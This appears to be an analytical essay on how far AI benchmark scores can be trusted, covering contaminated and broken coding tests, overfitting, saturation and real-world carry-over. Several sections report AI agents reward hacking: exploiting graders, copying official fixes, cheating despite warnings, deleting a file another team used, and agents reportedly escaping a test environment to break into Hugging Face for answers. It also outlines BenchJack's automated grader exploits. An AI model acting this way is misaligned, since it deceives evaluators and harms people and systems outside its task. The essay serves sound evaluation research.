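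GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a rough recollection of which software version had introduced it. These 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's total gain over the previous six months. Some of the passes may have been good guesses.

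To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about every task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail, which is strong evidence that this material was in their training data. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure to the test is plausible, but the examples don't establish it.

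The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better. However, the evidence included one of OpenAI's own models, and the tasks are public, so anyone can check the faulty tests.

### Faults in the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from longer and more realistic tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified use Python. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

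OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, in July 2026 by Ganhotra's dating, because of an audit of the public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and identified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It did not name another replacement, and instead called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

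The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of these were probably too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which accept incomplete work, as the main fault. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault, such as an unstated requirement. It may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code or reproduced the fix from its training data.

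Faults like these are also common outside coding. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of them, such as wrong reference answers or instructions that did not match the tests. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where grading is more complicated.

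The true share of tasks with a major problem is probably lower. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major problems and fully confirmed 73% of them. If that rate held throughout, about 19% of tasks would have a major problem, not counting any the agent missed. The audit measured defects rather than cheating, and many of the defects lower scores. When the researchers excluded the tasks that their more detailed audit had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank.

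### Passing the check without doing the task

Most agent benchmarks use a program to grade the agent's work, and the program can check only what its creators thought to check. An agent may find a way to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This resembles the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, except that the model itself exploits the measure, and its developer may not want it to. Reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking if a shortcut earns the same reward as a solution. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that developers must design training tasks carefully to avoid this.

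METR, an evaluation organisation, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had exploited faults in its scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they had not misunderstood what users wanted.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, had copied the official fix for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. If the model would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its score would have been about 61%.

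To find out how many benchmarks have exploitable graders, the same researchers built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in them. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It found 219 flaws and produced near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, so a benchmark with many single-task flaws could be less exposed than one with a single flaw that affected every task.

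After one round of fixes, BenchJack's original attacks almost always failed, but new ones succeeded on most of the benchmarks. Repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks to under 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on two of those. These four had kept the agent and the grader better separated from the start. The designers of the other benchmarks would have to rebuild their grading systems.

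These results show what a determined attacker could do, not what models do when they take the tests. BenchJack was given a benchmark's full code and told to find exploits. An ordinary agent has neither the code nor that instruction, so models could earn their scores without cheating even on a completely exploitable benchmark. Finding out whether they cheated would require reading the records of their runs.

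### How often models cheat

Prasad and colleagues used BaitBench to measure how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. It consists of three small data-analysis tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but doesn't help on hidden data. The agents' instructions were to raise the public score. Seven agents based on models from early 2026 attempted the tasks 180 times each. Two language models judged whether the agents had cheated, and 57.1% of their verdicts were yes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because many of its runs recorded no experiments at all.

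In half of the runs, the instructions also warned the agents against such shortcuts. Agents still took them at a rate of 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Only GPT-5.4's rate fell sharply, from 62.2% to 37.8%. Most of the agents also showed in their records that they recognised the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

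Prasad and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so the 57% is not an estimate of the share of benchmark results that are false. The rate also varied greatly between tasks, at 82.5% on one and 16.3% on another, where the labels were random and an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

The latest figures are much lower for some developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI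 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Anthropic's models hardly ever cheated on this test but cheated most of the time on BaitBench, and the two tests are too different to show whether its models improved. Google's models allow a better comparison, because Gray Swan gave Gemini 3.8 Flash and the two newer Gemini 4 models the same test. The newer ones cheated far less, though they may also differ in size and purpose. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs.

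Low rates of cheating may also depend on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A model that behaves well alone in Gray Swan's scenarios might therefore behave differently in a team.

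Answers can also leak through cheating. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Audit trails and their cost

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks. Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

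Companies already disclose some of this information. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI added a note about memorisation to the SWE-bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic disclosed that its own checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems. But OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either of the benchmarks it abandoned, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but did not disclose what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted.

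*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automated audit of 50 complex biology tasks cost under 15 dollars, or about 30 cents per task. At that rate, auditing all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro would cost about 220 dollars. Human review is far more expensive. Having five engineers review each of 286 flagged tasks would take 715 hours at half an hour per review. A small research group could afford the automated audit and have people review only the tasks it flags. Recalculating a score on the clean tasks costs almost nothing if the evaluator has kept the result for each task.

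A detailed public audit can reveal test items or show developers which weaknesses to exploit. Wohnig and colleagues suggest keeping new questions secret, running every model in the same sealed environment, and replacing some of the questions each round. The organisers would then publish the retired questions for inspection. Readers would have to trust the organisers until then, and somebody would have to keep paying for new questions.

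Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but a later review still found 82 faulty ones. The first audit also could not have anticipated what later models would memorise, so an audit trail would need a date and regular updates. Even an incomplete trail would let a buyer check whether a three-point lead remains after the known faulty tasks are removed, which a single published score can't show.

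## Whether higher scores carry over to fresh tests and real work

Researchers can fit a model to a benchmark by accident, even if nobody leaks the answers or exploits the grader. They try a change, keep it if the score goes up, and then try another. Some of the changes they keep will happen to help only on that particular set of questions. Theorists worried for years about this problem, called adaptive overfitting, because researchers reused popular test sets so many times. When some researchers later rebuilt the old tests to measure the overfitting, they found much less than the theory allows.

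### Why reusing a test ought to spoil it

Suppose that researchers settle on $k$ models before they see any scores, and then run them all on a test of $n$ questions, each marked right or wrong. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far luck can move the scores. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every model's score lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

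of its true accuracy. On a test of 10,000 questions, with a probability of 95%, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The margin grows slowly because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

The calculation assumes that the models don't depend on the test questions. A researcher who designs a model after seeing earlier scores breaks that assumption, and the margin can then be far too small. For example, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set would score close to 50%. The contestant then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that the sets now beat chance on this test by about 0.4 points on average. Finally, the contestant answers each question by a majority vote of the sets. The small advantages add up, so the combined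 answers score about 60% on this test, though they would score 50% on new questions.

Choosing the best of the 1,000 random sets would have given a score of about 51.6%. Learning from all the scores inflates the result much more, and the inflation grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of the square root of a logarithm. With 4,000 random sets, the contestant would reach about 69%. Freiesleben and Zezulka accordingly treat independence as a condition that researchers can relax, because an adaptively reused test can still give a good estimate of a model's error, though it may need many more questions to do so.

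Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions, shows contestants a running score on one part of the hidden data and uses another part to decide the winner. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition with close to 2,000 participants in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its running score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

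### The Ladder

An organiser can limit the damage by telling contestants less. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm that handles each of a team's submissions as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the team's best posted score by more than a fixed margin $\eta$, post the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, post the team's old best score again.

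With a margin of two points, the contestant with the random answers would almost certainly see the same number 1,000 times and could not tell which sets to reverse. The guarantee comes from counting. A posted score that must rise by at least two points each time can change at most 50 times, so there are relatively few possible histories of feedback. The organiser can treat the models that might follow from each history as if the team had fixed them in advance, and apply the ordinary bound to all of them. For a suitable margin, the error in the posted best score after $k$ submissions is at most of the order of

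$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The error again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. But halving the error now takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times for models fixed in advance, and a team gets no credit for a real improvement smaller than the margin.

Blum and Hardt found that the algorithm worked well on the actual submissions from a Kaggle contest. But a team with several accounts gets more feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a flaw in the algorithm that lets contestants overfit severely when the test set is small.

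### Rebuilding ImageNet

For years, researchers borrowed designs that had done well on ImageNet and published whatever did better. To test whether this had inflated scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs in the same way as ImageNet's creators had and ran well-known models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

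Scores fell less for the newer, more accurate models. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, those models' scores should have fallen most, since their designers had the most past scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore blamed small differences in how they had collected the images, which made the new test slightly harder. When they chose photographs whose labels more people had agreed on, most of the drop disappeared.

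The result matters more to people who rely on a model's absolute score than to people who only need to know how models rank. If a model's accuracy falls from 76% to 63% on a fresh test, it makes 37 mistakes per 100 photographs instead of 24, which would be a serious problem for anyone who had planned a product around the old score. Someone choosing between two models would probably still have picked the better one using the old scores.

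Kaggle contests allow a broader check because they include a second hidden test. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the scores shown during the contest with the final scores in more than a hundred contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that the two scores generally move together, although both vary a good deal. The physics team's fall from first to eighth was evidently unusual, and it was small in a field of nearly 2,000 participants.

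Two explanations seem plausible for why so much reuse of test sets did so little harm. One is that researchers mostly test ideas that they have other reasons to believe in and that already worked on data they held back themselves, rather than trying to extract the answers. The other is that they tend to ignore any score that doesn't beat the current best, which throws away information much as the Ladder does. Low rates of overfitting in past contests don't establish either explanation.

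The ranking of models on ImageNet also held up on different data. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. In another study, Salaudeen and Hardt took six influential algorithms that had raised ImageNet scores, trained them on a different dataset called ImageNot, and found similar improvements. This is stronger evidence of real progress than results on a new set of ImageNet photographs, because a method that only suited ImageNet should not have helped on ImageNot.

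The ordering was less reliable for models with similar scores. About 20% of ImageNet's photographs have more than one reasonable label, and when experts supplied all the reasonable labels, the gaps between models shrank. Slightly distorting the images also sharply reduced accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores justify claims about which models classify images better, but not about how often a model will be right.

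### What language models change

Competitors on ImageNet usually trained on the same photographs. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so some prepare for a test much more than others. This can raise models' scores and also put the models in the wrong order, so rankings on today's leaderboards may not be as stable as they were on ImageNet. The computer scientist Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, calls ImageNet's stable ordering "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". Recht and colleagues tested only one kind of change, a fresh and somewhat harder sample of the same task.

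Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark score. Developers can use it as a compass, to find out which of two versions is better, or as a certificate, to show that a model is good enough for a particular job. A compass only has to rank models reliably, but for a certificate the score itself must be meaningful in the setting where people will use the model. Koyejo thinks researchers who defend benchmarks usually have the compass in mind, while critics usually attack the certificate, so they can both be right.

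The consequences of trusting a misleading score also differ. A developer who follows one may waste a round of training. If a company releases an unready model because its score passed some threshold, the harm usually falls on people who had no say in the test. Companies can try out a model before they commit to it, but regulators often can't, and developers will aim at any threshold that regulators write into a rule. Regulators therefore need the strongest evidence but have the least opportunity to gather it.

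The division is useful but a little too neat, because a customer who picks the top model from a leaderboard is both relying on the ordering and deciding what to use. Koyejo answers that the evidence needed depends on the purpose, since the best model in a group may still not be good enough.

### From a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka break the reasoning into steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The table applies four of their steps to a high score on a coding benchmark.

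| Step | What someone infers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new tasks from the same source. | The test tasks are independent of the model, come from one source at random, and are numerous enough. |
| Extrapolation | It would also do well on other coding benchmarks. | Results hold up on related tasks and under other reasonable scoring rules. |
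| Conceptualization | It is good at software engineering. | The tasks cover the essential parts of the work, and the scoring rule rewards good work. |
| Decision | A company should let it write software. | The decision reflects real costs and benefits, treats people fairly and has no harmful wider effects. |

A failure at one step undermines everything that depends on it. ImageNet's scoring rule illustrates the third step. A model could make five guesses for each photograph and get full credit if one matched the label. If the photograph showed a miniature schnauzer, a model that guessed that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan would be marked right. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects in the background would be marked wrong, though its guesses arguably fit the picture better.

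People often draw broad conclusions from a test score without checking whether the test supports them. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of hard science questions that people often cite as evidence of general reasoning ability.

A model's average score is a weak guide to how it will do on individual questions, even on the same test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the school mathematics problems of AIME. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure gives the same estimate for an easy problem as for a very hard one. They instead rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales of what each question demands, such as logical reasoning or subject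 knowledge, and estimated 15 models' abilities on the same scales. A model that has reached only level 2 in some ability will probably fail a question that demands level 4.

This method predicted success on individual questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks, better than methods that didn't account for what each question required. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks require abilities they aren't supposed to measure, or cover only part of the range of difficulty in the ability they are supposed to measure. Some high scores may therefore fail to carry over because the test never measured what its name suggested, even if developers didn't aim at it.

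### When the top scores bunch together

A compass is no use if the best models all get the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this for 60 text benchmarks and judged 29 of them to be highly saturated. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1 - s_5$, and divided it by its standard error, $SE$, to get an index between 0 and 1:

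$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right].$$

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. A benchmark with an index near zero still separates the leaders clearly.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, for example, the best model might score 90% and the fifth 88%. Treated as a test of 100 questions, the benchmark has an index of 0.82 and counts as saturated. With the real number of questions, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero.

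Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice mattered by using the full number of questions instead. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. Their measure therefore ranks benchmarks fairly reliably, but it is not a reliable guide to how saturated each one is.

The study found no difference between private and public test sets, although private ones were expected to stay useful longer. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but this trend could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions.

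Saturation also doesn't show whether ability carries over. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral because the top scores also bunch together when a test is sound and every leading model has mastered the subject.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

One way to look for weaknesses behind high scores is to test whether models answer consistently. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers had 18 models answer every question six times.

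The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right when given four tries at each of the four questions in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Much of this drop follows mathematically from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that was right 99% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get 16 in a row only 85% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, which would imply 70%. It did much better than that because it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Users can work around such mistakes more easily than random ones, because they can learn which tasks to avoid. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came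 from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

The gaps between models also widened when scoring required consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might think the two models were almost interchangeable, which could be a serious mistake for a task that runs unattended thousands of times.

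Kelly and colleagues kept only easy questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong, so the 85.8% does not measure how reliable these models are on easy tasks in general. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this mix may have made the exam somewhat easier for OpenAI's models, which took three of the top four places.

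Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models scored on single tries. Even this figure is generous, because the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three in four people solved. Nobody tested people on the whole families four times, so there is no human result to compare with the 85.8%.

People and models struggled with different things. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, whereas people did best on visual questions. Across 19 types of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64. This is a problem for anyone who judges a model as they would a person, because it is safe to assume that a colleague who can solve hard logic problems can also count mugs, but not that a model can.

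The models' ranking did not fully carry over either. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Intelligence Index in November 2026, came ninth on this exam, with 73.7% on whole families. The two tests may measure different abilities, but first place on the broad index did not predict which model would make the fewest elementary mistakes.

### Work that somebody accepts

Coding allows a more direct comparison, since software maintainers routinely decide which changes to accept. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff reviewed the code and found none of it ready to use as it stood. It typically lacked tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards.

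METR followed this in March 2026 by asking maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose faults contributed to its retirement. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes, so scores on the benchmark greatly overstated how often these models produced acceptable work. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which could not revise their code after a review as a human programmer would. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are much stronger.

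People who use AI professionally seem to know that score levels are unreliable. Koyejo summarises interviews that Hardy and colleagues published in 2025 with practitioners who had used benchmarks or decided against them. All of them used scores to compare models. Academics thought public benchmarks were good enough for tracking research progress. People in product development and policy often thought them inadequate for important decisions, even when their own organisation had built the benchmark for the task. Interviews can't show whether that distrust is justified, but it matches what the maintainers found in their reviews.

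METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses records of actual work and shows that reports of newly found software vulnerabilities rose in 2026. Most of the extra reports for the widely used programs cURL and OpenSSL credited AI, but only a small share did for Firefox, Microsoft's products and the large public databases. The increase was generally smaller for more serious flaws, and the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit grew much more slowly. AI evidently finds real flaws outside tests, but a raw count of them would exaggerate the practical effect, much as a benchmark score can.

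### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers the best evidence that higher scores carry over to fresh tests and real work. Developers had spent years trying to raise scores on school problems such as GSM8K, then competition problems such as AIME, and then the research-level problems of FrontierMath. In mid-2025, models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils (Fortune, 2026). A year later, one of Anthropic's models settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

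In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the function's nontrivial zeros on a single line.

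djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Only a few years earlier, people were mocking the leading models because they could not consistently multiply numbers.

The usual reasons for doubting a score are weak here. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. A program can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean, and 42% of OpenAI's problems came with a complete proof of this kind. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it, but this can be quick. For the result on the zeta function, the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

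The models also did more than search for counterexamples, which account for only 21% of OpenAI's 372 problems. Some proofs applied known ideas where nobody had thought to use them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

Publishing only the successes hardly weakens this evidence that OpenAI's model can do original mathematics, since one correct proof of a famous conjecture is enough to show it. The failures matter a great deal for estimating how likely the model is to solve the next problem. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Solving an open problem is a direct use of mathematical ability, so it doesn't need the extra argument required to connect a high benchmark score to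 that ability.

It can be less clear how much of a result is due to the AI and how much to the people using it. Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, used to credit AI only with results it had reached entirely on its own. Epoch AI changed this policy in September 2026, after several cases in which people had steered the AI towards a solution. The results also come from mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, so they give much less reason to expect the same progress in work such as management or teaching, where results are harder to check.

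None of this establishes that the benchmarks caused the ability, though the order of events fits that idea. Developers pursued mathematics tests, and their models then became exceptionally good at mathematics. Some evidence also suggests that developers found the tests useful. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and is the only organisation to have bought access to the programs that check answers to Epoch AI's open problems. It might use these programs to improve its models, or just to measure the models or advertise the results.

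Other changes over the same years could have had the same effect. Companies trained models with far more computing power and learned to use reinforcement learning, which works especially well in mathematics because a program can often check whether an answer is right. Automatic checking also makes mathematics easy to turn into a benchmark. Mathematical ability and mathematics benchmarks could therefore have advanced together even if no developer had cared about its place on a leaderboard.

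Researchers could help separate these explanations by training two groups of models with equal computing power. They would choose data and methods for one group by its scores on mathematics benchmarks, and for the other by something unrelated, such as how well the models predict ordinary text. They would then give both groups the same unsolved problems. Apple's researchers did something similar on a small scale by selecting training text to match different benchmarks, but they measured the effect with other benchmarks. Repeating this with models strong enough to solve open problems would be very expensive, and each group would need more than one model because two models can differ a good deal by luck alone.

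## Which account fits the findings

Models have become very good at mathematics since developers began to chase mathematics scores. The benchmarks may have made their own description of AI come true, depending on what a benchmark describes. For option pricing, Ortmann insisted on identifying what a theory describes before asking whether the theory had changed it. The same precaution helps here because people use one score to make at least four different claims. Suppose a company announces that its model got 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

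| Referent | What people take the score to show | What would make the benchmark Barnesian |
|---|---|---|
| The score on this test | The model solves 95% of these problems. | Using the test makes reported scores match performance on it more closely. |
| The construct | The model is good at mathematical reasoning. | Scores become a better guide to reasoning because developers aim at them. |
| The ranking | The model is better than those below it. | Ranking a model first helps to make it the best. |
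| Progress in AI | AI advances by getting better at tasks like these. | The field comes to advance in this way because people treat it as the way to advance. |

### The theory built into a test

Writing a test of mathematical reasoning requires some view of what mathematical reasoning is. GSM8K checks only the final answer to a word problem, which amounts to defining reasoning as whatever reliably produces correct answers. *Theory Trace Card* (2026), a paper on tests of social abilities, argues that benchmarks routinely leave such views unstated, which lets readers mistake success on a narrow task for broad competence. It proposes a short form that records how a benchmark defines an ability, which parts of that ability it tests and what conclusions its results can support.

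In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI, and record scores as progress towards it. They argue that these benchmarks are not valid measures of anything so general. Inferring progress in AI from a result on one test could be a mistake even if the test measured its own construct perfectly.

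*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) examines how an unstated theory can survive even when researchers try to escape it. Its example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns by itself from the world, instead of only while engineers train it. They would test such a system by comparing how many attempts it and a person need to learn a new task, and by counting how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could pass such tests without learning in the intended way. For example, a model that had already practised thousands of related tasks might need very few attempts at a new one. A better test would cut off the system's feedback from its surroundings and check whether the system stops improving.

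This is a useful test for that claim, because "learning by itself" describes how a system works. It is less useful when people care only about the result. Someone who wants a correct proof doesn't need to know whether the model that wrote it reasons like a mathematician. Kalaitzidis mostly treats abilities as defined by their mechanisms, which is also a theoretical commitment that a benchmark's users may not share.

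### The score and the construct

The claim about the score itself is the easiest to settle. A score reports how a model did on a set of questions, so it changes when the model improves. It normally matches the model's performance before anyone aims at the test, so aiming at the test can hardly make the match closer, as a Barnesian effect would. Aiming at the test does change the models that take it, which is what MacKenzie calls effective performativity, but we can be very confident that the benchmark is not Barnesian. If anything, competition has occasionally made the match worse, as when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that nobody could download.

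For the construct, a Barnesian claim easily meets the condition about use, since developers choose training data and methods by their scores. It has more trouble with the condition about movement, because scores would have to become a better guide to ability. Most of the measurements point the other way:

- Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer models' lead on MMLU came almost entirely from practice with multiple-choice questions.
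- When Apple's researchers chose training text to match ten benchmarks, the model did better on those ten and worse on 39 others.
- Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This shows a gap at one date, however, and the gap might have been just as large before developers aimed at the benchmark.

The models also became much more capable over the same period, as the solutions to open mathematics problems show. Real progress with an inflated score is therefore the best fit among the outcomes that Goodhart's law helps to distinguish. We can be fairly confident of this for the much-studied language benchmarks of the early 2020s, but less so for the agent benchmarks of 2026, because practice on one kind of agent task seems to improve performance on others and nobody has compared the leading agents after equal preparation.

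Apple's experiment partly meets the condition about cause. It shows that aiming at different tests produces models with different abilities, but not that aiming at a test makes the test more accurate, which a Barnesian claim about the construct requires.

Competition could still make benchmark scores more accurate if it eventually pushed all developers to prepare equally thoroughly, because scores would then no longer reflect differences in preparation. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agree much better once every model has had the same practice. In that experiment, though, the researchers provided the practice themselves. Developers have different budgets and customers, and they keep most of their training data secret, so there is little reason to expect them to prepare equally on their own.

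### The ranking

A company might stay in first place on Arena partly because it was already there. Arena showed the leading models in more battles, which gave their developers more user requests, and Singh and colleagues found that these requests were useful training data.

Researchers have evidence for each of these steps but have not shown that the whole chain determines who leads. The companies at the top also had the most computing power and money, and would probably have stayed near the top without Arena's data. A Barnesian effect on rankings is plausible but probably explains only a small part of the order.

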